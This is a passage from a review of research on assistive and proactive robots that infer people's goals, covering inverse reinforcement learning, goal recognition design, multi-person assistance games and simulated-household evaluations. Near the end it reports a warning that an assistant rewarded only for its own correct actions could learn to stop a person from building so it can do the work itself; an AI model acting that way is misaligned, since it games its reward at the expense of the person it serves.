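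Even when both conditions hold, the person and the robot must agree on what each action means. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a blue and a red button for requesting a blue or a red object. Using the blue button to request the red object works just as well as the obvious pairing if both players expect it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac choose a convention by starting from a person who acts alone, which they expect both sides to find natural. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning which of several options is best. Treating the person's choices purely as messages could give the best possible learning, but the results could be arbitrarily bad if the robot interpreted the messages differently from how the person meant them.

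### Do people teach in this way?

Suppose a diner wants two bites, and her robot assumes she wants either two pieces of melon or one piece each of melon and bread. She eats a piece of melon first. By the logic of the block example, a pragmatic robot should bring more melon, because a diner who wanted one of each would have started with the bread, though it is doubtful that anyone eats this way.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to take a teaching person literally or to read lessons into the actions of someone who isn't teaching. They proved that the second mistake never gives a better result than the first in any game where both players share the same reward. A literal robot is, by definition, the best partner for a person who acts as if alone, so a pragmatic robot, which looks for lessons, can't do better with that person. A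 person who teaches adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a person who acts as if alone.

The block example illustrates this. The table gives the share of games that end in the right shape, assuming the builder wants the wide shape 20% of the time, the robot knows this, and everyone follows their model perfectly.

| | Builder acts as if alone | Builder teaches |
|---|---|---|
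| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right when the builder teaches, but when she doesn't, it fails whenever she wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side. So the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of builders teach. If builders wanted the wide shape just 5% of the time, about 90% of them would have to teach for it to do better.

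Milli and Dragan also tested their argument on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Stepping on some colours lost points, and a robot had to infer those colours from the person's route. One group played only for points. The other group knew that a learner would see their route, and earned a bonus for the learner's score. The pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were, as the proof predicts. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though the difference was not significant.

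One reason is that people differ. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still better than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A model that predicted their routes better didn't help either, because predicting behaviour better doesn't always mean inferring the goal better. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may work better if people find them easier to teach.

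A later experiment gives more support to the idea that people try to be informative. Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, had 80 pairs of people play ten games each in which they moved coloured blocks between rooms. One player had a secret goal, and the other, the helper, could move a block or pass. Both had instructions to cooperate, but nobody told the first player to teach. When the first player opened with a useful move, it tended to rule out more of the 48 possible goals than a randomly chosen useful move would have. The experiment doesn't show that people do this reliably enough for a robot to treat one move as proof of a goal. The helpers evidently didn't treat it as proof, since they passed on more than 40% of their first turns. Players may also not expect a robot to pick up on the hints they would give a human helper.

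Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is true in the block example, where a builder can get the wide shape from the pragmatic robot by putting her first block at the side, or the tall shape by putting it on top. With the literal robot, a builder who wants the wide shape fails every time, even though the robot's average performance looks good. The reply is strongest for people with unusual goals and for those who use the same robot often enough to learn how it reacts. It doesn't help a first-time user who starts with a side block because both places seemed equally good to her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their reply with proofs and calculations for the block task, but did not test it with people.

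### Less than perfect users

The ceiling for a literal robot is a more dependable result for real users than the pragmatic robot's ability to exceed it. If a perfectly rational builder can't get the wide shape from a literal robot, a less reliable one can't either. The pragmatic robot needs a builder who is close to perfect. With a starting belief of 0.2 and the imagined robot's β still at 1, seeing a side block raises the pragmatic robot's belief to only 0.31 if the builder's β is 1, compared with 0.71 at a β of 5 and 0.95 at a β of 10.

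Limited hand control further reduces how much one action can reveal. Suppose the builder teaches perfectly but her hand slips one time in ten, so the block ends up in the other place. A side block then has a probability of 0.9 if she wants the wide shape and 0.1 if she wants the tall one, so seeing one multiplies the odds of the wide shape by nine. If the robot's starting belief in the wide shape was below 0.1, a single move can't bring it above one half. A robot that ignores slips will become certain of the wrong goal one time in ten.

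A robot can recover from such mistakes if people can correct it. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the assistant once built the walls of a house too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated player and tested it with real ones. The real players needed significantly fewer actions to build their houses with the assistant than alone, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. However, some mistakes a robot can make with a fork are much harder to undo than an extra block in Minecraft.

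## Theory: changing the environment and serving several people

The inference ceiling arises when one action serves several goals equally well, which depends partly on the room. A robot can therefore learn more about a person's goals by watching them in several settings, or in the same setting after someone has rearranged it.

### Why one setting fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring, from a person's actions, the reward they pursue. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give three reasons why observing a person in one setting can't identify that reward, even if the person always acts perfectly. First, any behaviour is consistent with the person being indifferent to everything. Second, doubling all her rewards, or adding the same amount to each, leaves her behaviour unchanged. Third, substantively different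 rewards can make the same behaviour best. Observing her in more settings helps only with the third problem. Amin and Singh regard the doubling as harmless, like counting in cents instead of dollars.

In one example, a person in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. She may value only x, or she may also value square y and pass through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls distinguishes between these explanations. In one new maze, her route shows that she values y. In another, she goes to y when it is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. With a discount factor of 0.8, a person who chooses y at four steps over x at eleven must value y at least 0.8^7, or about a fifth, as much as x. Similarly, a diner who always picks melon over bread may like bread or hate it, and the robot will find out which when the restaurant runs out of melon.

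Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can design any setting needs only a few to work out how much a person values each state. The learner offers choices between pairs of states until it has found the best and the worst. It then offers a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds after each answer. If the diner takes bread over a 50% chance of melon, for example, the next offer is a 75% chance. Each answer halves the range of possible values for a state, and one setting can test many states at once. For 100 states and a precision of one hundredth, about 20 settings are enough if the learner sees what the person would do in every state.

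Nobody can rebuild a home that freely, but Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best estimate of these rewards was wrong by more than 5 on some square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible narrowed them down effectively. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to cases where the learner can't ask what the person would do in a particular state. Each new environment then takes some of the person's time, so the choice of environments matters.

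### When the remaining uncertainty is harmless

A robot doesn't need to know a person's exact reward if every reward that fits its data would lead it to give the same help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Data are good enough for a task if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also produce the same result in the task. A robot that only has to fetch the diner's favourite food needs to know that she likes melon best, but not whether she likes it twice or ten times as much as bread.

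A reward that fits a person's behaviour in one environment can make a robot act wrongly in another. Suppose a robot learns a person's reward for carrying tea in a kitchen where one cup in ten spills. Under the person's true reward, a safe delivery is worth 1 and a spill −5, which averages 0.4 per trip. A reward of 0 for a safe delivery and 4 for a spill also averages 0.4, so the person's behaviour in that kitchen fits both. On a slippery floor where half the cups spill, the averages become −2 and 2. A robot with the true reward would stop carrying tea, but one with the other reward would continue. A designer would reject a reward for spilling tea as absurd, but could miss less obvious errors of this kind.

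Skalse and colleagues proved that such data may leave the learned reward practically unconstrained when actions have different effects in the new setting. The proof requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out, and this ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state, or on the state and the action. Their results also assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the person chooses, so a real robot that has watched a few dozen meals will learn less about the reward than the theory allows.

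### Arranging a room so that goals show early

A designer can change how soon evidence of a person's goal arrives, even if they can't change what the robot infers. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, call a path non-distinctive if it could be the start of a shortest route to more than one goal. The worst-case distinctiveness of a layout is the length of its longest non-distinctive path. This is the most steps a person can take before their goal becomes clear, assuming they always take a shortest route, every step has the intended effect and the observer sees everything.

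Consider a small kitchen in which a person can move one square at a time, but not diagonally. She wants something from either the fridge or the sink, and a stool stands between them.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | Fridge | Stool | Sink |
| Row 3 | | | |
| Row 2 | | | |
| Row 1 | | Person | |

Both goals are four steps away, three up and one to the side. She can go up the middle for two steps before she has to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 2. Moving the stool down to row 3 lowers this value to 1. Moving it to row 2, directly in front of her, lowers the value to 0 because she has to turn at once, but both goals are still four steps away. In an airport example, Keren and colleagues lower the value from 4 to 0 with one barrier, and they require that no shortest route gets longer. For someone in a wheelchair, though, a route with the same number of squares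 may be harder if it starts with a tight turn.

With two goals, worst-case distinctiveness can't exceed the length of the shortest route to the nearer goal. Placing the bread directly in front of the melon reaches this maximum if the fork can pass over the bread.

The guarantee may not hold when people take indirect routes. Suppose the person in the kitchen may take up to two steps more than necessary. With the stool in its original place, she can keep her goal ambiguous for four steps. With the stool in front of her, she can keep it ambiguous for five if she goes up the left side, crosses to the middle and stops in the gap that the stool used to fill. The change that was best for a perfectly efficient person therefore makes the worst case slightly worse for her. A robot that weighs probabilities would usually guess her goal earlier, but without a guarantee.

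A 2020 survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas describes extensions for people who take detours and for actions that sometimes fail. If a person ends up in the intended square only 80% of the time, a step to the right no longer proves that she meant to go right. The survey also suggests moving furniture in the home of a user with a disability so that a monitoring system can detect earlier that the user is heading for a hot oven.

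However, the stool may have been left where it is for a reason. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) proposes that a robot can learn what people want from a room before seeing anyone act, because the people who live there have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken on the most direct path through a room, its owner has probably been walking around it. The robot considers each possible reward, simulates how a person with that reward would have behaved in the past, and calculates how likely the room would be to look as it does now. If the vase would have survived with probability 0.9 if its owner cared about it and 0.1 if she did not, a robot that began with even odds would become 90% sure that she cares.

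How much an arrangement reveals about people's preferences depends on how long they have lived with it, so a vase placed five minutes ago reveals little. In a shared home, the robot also has to work out whose preference the arrangement reflects. A stool between the fridge and the sink may be where someone sits to wash up. Moving it would make her goals easier to infer, but it would also make the kitchen harder for her to use.

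### When the person is wrong about the robot

In the cases so far, the person has understood the situation at least as well as the robot. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies people who misjudge what the robot can do when they state a goal. It describes a goal as a set of facts that should be true at the end. A stated goal is misaligned with the true one if the robot has at least one plan that achieves everything the person stated but not everything they wanted.

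In one example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The robot could use the nearest leaves, which are at the bottom of the cupboard and of poor quality. The user wants good tea but hasn't said so, perhaps because it never occurred to her that the robot might use the bad leaves. She also suggests a plan in which the robot fetches the ladder, climbs it, takes down the good leaves and makes the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

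The plan is useless as an instruction but informative as evidence. The robot simulates it in the world as the user imagines it, and gets the end state she expects, with tea made, good leaves used and the ladder used. If her plan would give her what she wants in that imagined world, then

stated goal ⊆ true goal ⊆ expected end state.

If the robot can bring about the whole expected end state in its own way, it needs no further information. Here the ladder prevents that, so the robot asks about individual facts. It chooses its questions partly by checking which facts would explain the effort in the user's plan. Suppose her plan takes seven steps, but making any tea takes only three. With a rationality index of 1, a fact that would still allow a three-step plan gets a weight of e^(−4), or about 0.02. If tea with good leaves takes seven steps in her imagined world, the fact that the leaves are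 good gets a weight of 1. The ladder also gets a high weight, so the robot has to ask whether she cares about it. Once she says no, it can look for another way to get the good leaves.

In this example the robot asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. It needed no questions in 13 of them but about 29 in the hardest, which is too many for a simple household task. The robot must also know exactly what the user believes about it, which is a lot to assume when it doesn't know her preferences about tea. The definition is so strict that almost any everyday request counts as misaligned, since there is nearly always some perverse way to satisfy it.

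A designer can instead change the environment to remove perverse ways of achieving the goal. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, count the facts that differ between the end state the person expects and the one the robot produces. In their example, a user asks a robot to water the plants in a greenhouse and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose and splashes the heat lamps, which shatter and start a fire. If the relevant facts are "plants watered", "lamps intact" and "fire", the end states differ on two of the three, although the robot did what the user asked.

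The robot usually doesn't know which plan the user has in mind, so Sikes and colleagues compute the largest and smallest possible differences over all plans. If the largest is zero, every way of obeying gives the expected result. Taking the hose away achieves this, but moving it to the far end of the greenhouse doesn't, because the robot could still fetch it. In the tea example, the equivalent change is throwing out the bad leaves. The user then doesn't have to answer questions about tea quality, but she also can't ask for the cheap tea when she wants it. The method found the smallest sufficient change in under two minutes on average for each of 25 planning problems. It too needs a model of what the user believes, and none of these tests involved people.

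### Several people and one robot

People may change their behaviour to influence a robot, especially when they share it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extend the assistance game to one robot and any number of people, each with their own rewards. In the version they analyse, the people first make choices that show what they like, and the robot then acts to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards.

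A made-up example shows how this can give someone a reason to mislead the robot. Five residents of a care home choose their own lunches for several days, after which a robot picks one dish a day for all of them. It gives each dish one point for every resident who kept choosing it, then serves the dish with the most points, breaking ties at random. Two residents choose bread and two choose soup. The fifth values melon at 3, bread at 2 and soup at 0. If she honestly chooses melon, bread and soup tie, and the robot's lunches are worth an average of 1 to her. If she pretends to like bread best, bread wins and each lunch is worth 2 to her.

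A cleverer robot might close this loophole, but it can't close all of them. Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting and similar procedures, implies that with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, no deterministic procedure can guarantee everyone a way of acting that is best whatever the others do. When the fifth resident pretends, she loses 1 on every lunch she chooses herself, because she eats bread instead of melon, and gains 1 on every lunch the robot chooses. Pretending therefore benefits her only if the robot chooses more lunches than she does.

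A second paper that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), found that this effect can solve the problem if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions, because those actions then reveal their preferences. This solution may not suit physical assistance, since a person who can't lift a fork earns very little of the reward alone. The people who depend most on the robot would have the most to gain from misleading it, and their honest choices would also be the hardest to observe. But a family at dinner may not be acting strategically at all.

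Suppose now that everyone is honest and the robot knows each person's rewards as well as it can from watching them. The diner and her friend both want the last piece of melon. On the robot's scale, it is worth 10 to the diner and 6 to the friend, so giving it to the diner produces the larger total reward. But the friend would behave the same way if all her rewards were doubled. The melon would then be worth 12 to her, and the robot would have to give it to her instead. The choice of units doesn't matter when the robot serves one person, but here it determines who gets the melon. If the robot rescales each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1, the two tie, provided that getting the melon is the best outcome for each and losing it is the worst.

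Under the noisily rational model, people make fewer mistakes when they care more, but a robot can use this to compare two people's preferences only if it knows how error-prone each person is. If the friend picks the melon side 95% of the time and the diner 80%, a robot that assumes the same rationality index for both will infer that the friend's preference is about twice as strong (ln 19 against ln 4). But the diner's hand may slip more often, in which case the robot would be giving her less weight because of her disability.

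Someone therefore has to decide how to compare the two people, and whether to maximize a sum at all. Options include having them take turns, cutting the piece in half, and giving priority to the person who needs the robot in order to eat.

### Is full alignment impossible?

In *Acceptable Misalignment* (October 2026), van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues concluded more generally from difficulties like these that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice. They focus on robots that keep learning new skills after people start using them, and on moral values more than tastes in food. Their argument has four premises. First, somebody must choose the robot's values, and not everyone can take part. Second, a short list of values leaves too much open, while a long one may contain conflicts. Third, values change. Fourth, it may not be possible to teach a robot values in their full complexity.

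Deciding who gets to choose is a real problem in a whole society. Four people at a table can all take part in the choice, but they may still disagree. If two of them each want the whole piece of melon, no action satisfies both, so full alignment with everyone is logically impossible. This argument doesn't apply to one person with one settled goal. A long list of values also need not cause a conflict in every situation, since one of the two may only want a taste.

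Change in a person's wishes is a weaker reason, because a robot that keeps learning can follow it, although the robot may make mistakes until it detects the change. The assistance games discussed so far mostly keep the goal fixed, so the issue does not arise.

The premise about teaching is more an open question than an established limit. By Skalse and colleagues' test, a robot can help a person perfectly even if much of that person's reward remains unlearned. In the block game, a pragmatic robot with a builder who teaches perfectly makes the right shape every time, so full alignment is possible in a small enough world. But the spilled tea example shows that a reward that worked in one place can fail in another, and a robot that keeps learning will keep meeting new situations.

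The premises therefore support a weaker claim than theoretical impossibility. Van Lier and colleagues mostly describe things that might go wrong, so to conclude that incidents will keep happening, they must also assume that the robot is used a great deal, which is a reasonable assumption. A feeding robot that misreads one meal in a thousand will do so about once a year for someone who eats three meals a day, and about a thousand times a year across a thousand such users.

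Their practical proposal, which depends only on this modest claim, is to ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. They set three conditions: credible limits on the possible harm, a justification for imposing it, and a judgment that people can revise. Whether the harm is limited depends on more than its probability. Bringing bread instead of melon may be tolerable even if it happens often, because the robot can go back for the melon, while a rare injury to someone's eye is not. The justification depends on who bears the risk and who had the power to accept it.

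Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages, starting in organizations such as hospitals and museums and moving later to private homes. At home, the robot could learn only behaviours within limits set during the earlier stage. This should catch some dangers, but it brings back the problem of who chooses. At the restaurant, the diner can accept a small risk of being jabbed by the fork in exchange for eating without a caregiver, but not on behalf of the friend sitting next to her. A group of experts and stakeholders would have to decide which risks and behaviours are acceptable, and its members may disagree just as the people at the table do. Limits meant to suit everyone in a hospital could also rule out something unusual that one disabled person needs at home. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages.

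## Simulated households: when a robot acts without being asked

If a robot carries a bowl to the table before its owner has asked for it, she may eat there, put the bowl back or take it somewhere else. A recording of how she behaved before the robot arrived can't show which she would do. Letting robots make such mistakes in real homes for weeks would be costly and risky, so Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested them on simulated people. Unlike a home trial, a simulation can repeat the same weeks with the same person for each robot, but the simulated person reacts only in ways the researchers have programmed.

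### Help compared with a day alone

Patel and Chernova assume that completing a goal has some value for a person and that each action towards it costs effort. The value depends partly on things the robot can't observe, such as how hungry she is. They judge a robot by comparing the day as it went with the day as it would have gone if the person had been alone:

net benefit = ΔV − ΔC

Here ΔV is the change in the total value of the goals achieved, and ΔC is the change in total effort. Suppose making breakfast alone takes a person 10 units of effort. If the robot sets the table and she spends only 7, ΔC is −3 and the net benefit is 3. If it sets out the wrong things and she spends 2 extra units putting them back, the net benefit is −2. A robot can also add value, for example by watering plants she would have let dry out.

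This baseline suits people who could do the chore themselves. A diner who can't lift a fork would eat nothing if she were alone, so a robot that always feeds her bread would score very well even if she wants melon. A meal with a human caregiver might be a better comparison for her.

Patel and Chernova then define three levels of proactivity by what the robot is not told.

| Level | The person's goal | How the person will act | Typical setting |
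|---|---|---|---|
| 0, reactive | Known | Known | Factory work in a fixed order |
| 1, collaborative | Known | Unknown | Assembling a product together |
| 2, unprompted | Unknown | Unknown | An ordinary home |

The 2022 review by Newman and colleagues classes a robot as reactive if it brings food when the diner presses a button. Under the newer definition, that robot is reactive only if it also knows which food she wants and what she will do in the meantime. The newer levels therefore classify robots by how much they have to infer, rather than by when they act, as the review did.

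### Good scores on recordings

Patel and Chernova's simulated people follow routines from a dataset that Patel, Prakash and Chernova built for an earlier method, SLaTe-PRO, in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023). The dataset covers three households and 24 activities, such as having breakfast and watching television. Its routines are adapted from an earlier dataset, described in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022). That dataset
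combines crowdsourced daily schedules with crowdsourced step-by-step scripts for each activity, set in identical apartments. The households' habits therefore resemble those of real households, but the weeks of activity were not recorded from real families.

In the 2023 test, SLaTe-PRO learned from 60 days of a household's routine, then predicted over ten more days which objects the person would move in the next half hour and where. The test used the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual moves that the robot predicted. A perfect score is 1.

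SLaTe-PRO scored 0.97 at predicting toothpaste use in one household, where the person used it at almost the same time every day. It scored 0.43 on activities whose start times varied by more than an hour. Patel and colleagues found that nothing earlier in the day predicted some choices within these activities, such as cereal or oatmeal for breakfast, so more observation could not have helped the robot predict them. Letting the robot ask questions, which the simulated person always answered correctly, raised the score on irregular activities to 0.49. Correct answers could still mislead the robot. After learning that the person didn't want cereal, it sometimes predicted oatmeal when she was not going to have breakfast.

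### A person who reacts

Patel and Chernova replayed the same routines but let the simulated person respond to the robot, using two versions of her. The scripted user follows the day's plan, skips any step the robot has already done and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them. The other user is played by gpt-4o-mini, a language model given the day so far and the next two hours of the plan. When the robot does something unplanned, this user accepts it, undoes it or moves the object to where she needs it. If the robot leaves a cereal bowl on the counter instead of the dining table, the scripted user carries it to the table at the usual time, while the language-model user may make her cereal at the counter.

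SLaTe-PRO's score fell from 0.634 on fixed recordings to 0.264 with the scripted user and 0.216 with the language-model user. STREAK, a 2025 method designed to keep learning as habits change, fell from 0.677 to 0.296 and 0.002, respectively.

Part of this drop occurs because F1 measures something different when the user reacts. On recordings, every correct prediction counts, but with a user who reacts, the robot gets credit only for moves she no longer has to make. Patel and Chernova also tested an oracle, a robot that knows every future move in the routine and acts one ten-minute step ahead. It can't help with several moves that fall within the same step, and it scored only 0.617 with the language-model user. That makes 0.617 a better benchmark for SLaTe-PRO than a perfect score, and SLaTe-PRO's 0.216 is about a third of it.

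### How GAP decides what to do

Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, is named after its three stages: grounding, anticipation and planning. It works in four steps.

1. **Finding goals.** A language model reads each day's log of object movements, groups them into episodes and names each one. It can revise the names, for instance by widening "cereal for breakfast" to "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" after a few days of oatmeal. For each goal, GAP then builds a graph of which movements tend to follow which, and when.
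2. **Inferring the current goal.** GAP keeps 1,000 guesses about what the person is doing, each with up to three unfinished goals. When she takes the milk out of the fridge, guesses that made this likely gain weight. This is a particle filter, an approximate version of the Bayesian update in the joystick example. GAP also gives each movement a small chance of belonging to no known goal.
3. **Predicting the next goal.** A transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, uses the day's earlier goals and their times to predict what the person will do next and when she will start. GAP can therefore prepare for breakfast before she has touched anything in the kitchen.
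4. **Choosing when to act.** GAP lists the movements it expects and considers any with a probability above 10%. It marks down those that are too early, those that depend on an unfinished step and those that the person tends to reject. The permitted lead time starts at 30 minutes. It then grows by about 1.7 minutes after a success and shrinks by about 3.3 after a reversal, so it settles where roughly one placement in three fails.

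These settings suit bowls and remote controls, which a person can simply put back.

The results in the table are percentages of the moves the person would have made alone. "Net saved" means the moves she could skip, minus the extra moves she made to undo the robot's work. "Disturbed" means the moves she still had to make, but from where the robot had left the object.

| Robot | Net saved, language-model user | Disturbed, language-model user | Net saved, scripted user | Disturbed, scripted user |
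|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| Language model alone | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| Oracle | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

One day in the data has 68 moves. At these rates, GAP would spare the language-model user 12 of them and disturb 8. The oracle would spare the user 30, and STREAK would add about 109 moves. STREAK might have done worse if Patel and Chernova had not limited it to two placements per step with this user. The robot that simply asked a language model what to do next also made far more work than it saved, so using a language model does not by itself explain GAP's success.

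Whether GAP's help is worthwhile depends on how much effort a disturbed move adds. The benefit disappears if finding and fetching a misplaced object takes, on average, as much extra effort as about 1.5 moves (17.7 divided by 11.7). That seems unlikely for someone who can see the bowl on the next counter, but for someone who uses a walker or has poor eyesight, one object on the wrong shelf could easily take more effort than that.

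With the language-model user, about a quarter of GAP's actions prepared for a goal the user had not yet started. These actions were right 53% of the time, compared with 62% for actions that helped with the user's current goal.

### How acting early changes the evidence

Acting early also affects what the robot can learn later. Suppose a person usually carries her bowl to the table at 8:10, and the robot starts bringing it at 8:00. If she leaves it there, the log no longer shows her moving the bowl herself, only that the robot brought it and she didn't object. She may have wanted the bowl, or she may have been planning to have toast and saw no reason to put the bowl away. If the robot treats every bowl she leaves on the table as evidence that she wanted it, it will become more confident each morning, even if its first guess was wrong.

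The language-model user can't show how often this would happen with real people, because its acceptance depends partly on its prompt. The prompt instructs it to save effort, and to undo a placement only if leaving the object there would do harm or if the person has no foreseeable use for it.

Rejected placements affect later evidence too. An object in an unusual place creates a situation the robot has never seen, so its next prediction is more likely to be wrong. Patel and Chernova prove that these errors can build up until the robot is wrong at every step, assuming that each error permanently raises the error rate by a fixed amount. If the rate starts at 10% and each error adds one percentage point, it reaches 100% after 90 errors, or about 235 steps on average. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which leaves out people who tidy up and robots that learn from their mistakes. Still,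 STREAK's results show that errors can grow out of control in practice.

Patel and Chernova tried removing the robot's rejected actions from its training data, but with the scripted user, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and disturbed moves rose by 19.1. They suggest that the robot then learned from a tidier home than the one it had to act in.

Another test used robots that only watched until the last five days. With the scripted user, GAP then saved a net 36.1% of moves, compared with 30.8% when it had been acting and retraining throughout. But it disturbed 16.0% of moves, compared with 10.1%. Watching an undisturbed routine gave it better evidence about what the person does alone, while acting presumably taught it which kinds of help she would accept.

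A robot's help can also change a person's goal. In Patel and Chernova's example, a busy person always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she has time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A robot that has learned her old routine perfectly will keep preparing for scrambled eggs. The simulation doesn't include this kind of change. Both simulated users keep the goals in the original routine, although the language-model user may sometimes pursue one early.

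### Learning from corrections when a preference changes

Newman's thesis includes a simulation in which the preference does change. Its method, BLR-HAC, first appeared in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024). The task represents chores such as loading a dishwasher. A simulated person picks an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong.

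BLR-HAC represents her preference as a table with a score for every combination of object and place. A transformer trained on 1,000 simulated preferences provides the initial scores, and a much simpler rule then updates them after each correction:

new scores = old scores − α × (robot's choice − person's choice)

Here α is the learning rate, and each "choice" is a 1 in the cell for that object and place, with 0 everywhere else. If a plate has a score of 0.6 for the top rack and 0.5 for the bottom, the robot puts it on top. With α = 1, if the person moves it to the bottom, the scores change to −0.4 and 1.5, so the robot will choose the bottom next time. If she leaves the plate where it is, the two choices cancel and the scores stay the same. The robot learns nothing from her silence, so it doesn't risk reading too much into it.

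Before any corrections, BLR-HAC chose the right place 77.1% of the time with five objects and five places, 67.3% with ten of each and 41.2% with 25 of each. Over the next 20 rounds, its accuracy improved about as much as that of a transformer that kept retraining all its parameters. With 25 objects and 25 places, each update takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for the transformer, so the robot doesn't have to pause while it learns.

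In another test, the simulated person switched preferences after the tenth round without telling the robot. Accuracy fell for every method, but it fell least for BLR-HAC, which then recovered about as well as the transformer in the two smaller settings. With 25 objects and places, the transformer recovered faster because, according to Newman, it made better use of the larger amount of data. A light update is therefore enough for small chores, but a robot learning a large kitchen may need longer retraining.

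The simulated person makes learning easier than a real one would. She corrects every mistake immediately by moving the object to exactly the right place. A real person may be too tired to move a badly placed cup, and the robot would then keep making the mistake. The simulated person's choices also come from the same kind of score table that the robot is trying to learn. Such a table can't represent someone who loads large dishes first to save space, because the right place for a cup then depends on what is already in the dishwasher.

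### Assistance with more than 10^400 possible goals

The Minecraft assistant by Laidlaw and colleagues has a much larger set of possible goals. When they first trained it with PPO, a standard learning method, it built at most about 7% of the house. It had to use a single noisy reward to learn both how to predict the house and how to build it. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build very little.

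AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. With one simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. A version that couldn't remember earlier moves gave no help, presumably because it's hard to infer much about a whole house from a single block.

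The choice of simulated player also affected how helpful the assistants were. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight players, including one that approximates the noisily rational model common in theoretical work. That player finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. It also predicted people's moves poorly, and assistants trained with it were among the least helpful. A player that only imitated recordings of people was too slow, finishing about 9%. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 26%.

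With this more realistic player, AssistanceZero cut the number of building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four. Sixteen real participants then built a house with each assistant and with an expert human helper. As in the simulation, AssistanceZero did better than the imitation-trained assistant, with participants rating its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the other assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

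This success may not carry over to homes. The participants could see a transparent outline of the house they had to build, so their goal was fixed and clear to them. The assistant also had a very large number of blocks to learn from.

In one test, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded a PPO assistant only for its own correct actions. They warn that such an assistant could learn to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself. Under Patel and Chernova's comparison with a day alone, the assistant would be rewarded for blocking the person only if that made the person better off.

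### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

STREAK saved Patel and Chernova's scripted user a fifth of her moves but more than doubled the work of their language-model user. Whether STREAK is useful therefore depends on which of these simulated users is closer to a real person, and nobody has tested that in this setting. GAP's result is more dependable because, apart from the oracle, it saved the most moves with both users.

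Studies of software assistants suggest that language models are imperfect stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more uniformly positive feedback, and more capable models did not reliably behave more like people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulated users were also worse substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English than for others. Both studies used conversations, so they offer little evidence of how a language model would react to a misplaced bowl. But they suggest that researchers should test a robot with several different simulated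 users and check the results with the people it is meant to help.

Researchers can also make the simulated people more varied. *PACT* (2026) gives them personality profiles and has a household robot decide over several days whether to ask or act. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), which tests software assistants, simulates users whose trust rises or falls over seven to ten days, because repeated interruptions may make someone less willing to accept help later. A simulated user like this might tolerate GAP's one failed placement in three on the first day but switch the robot off by the fifth. Researchers still have to choose how quickly trust falls in the simulation, and they can only learn the actual rate by studying real users.

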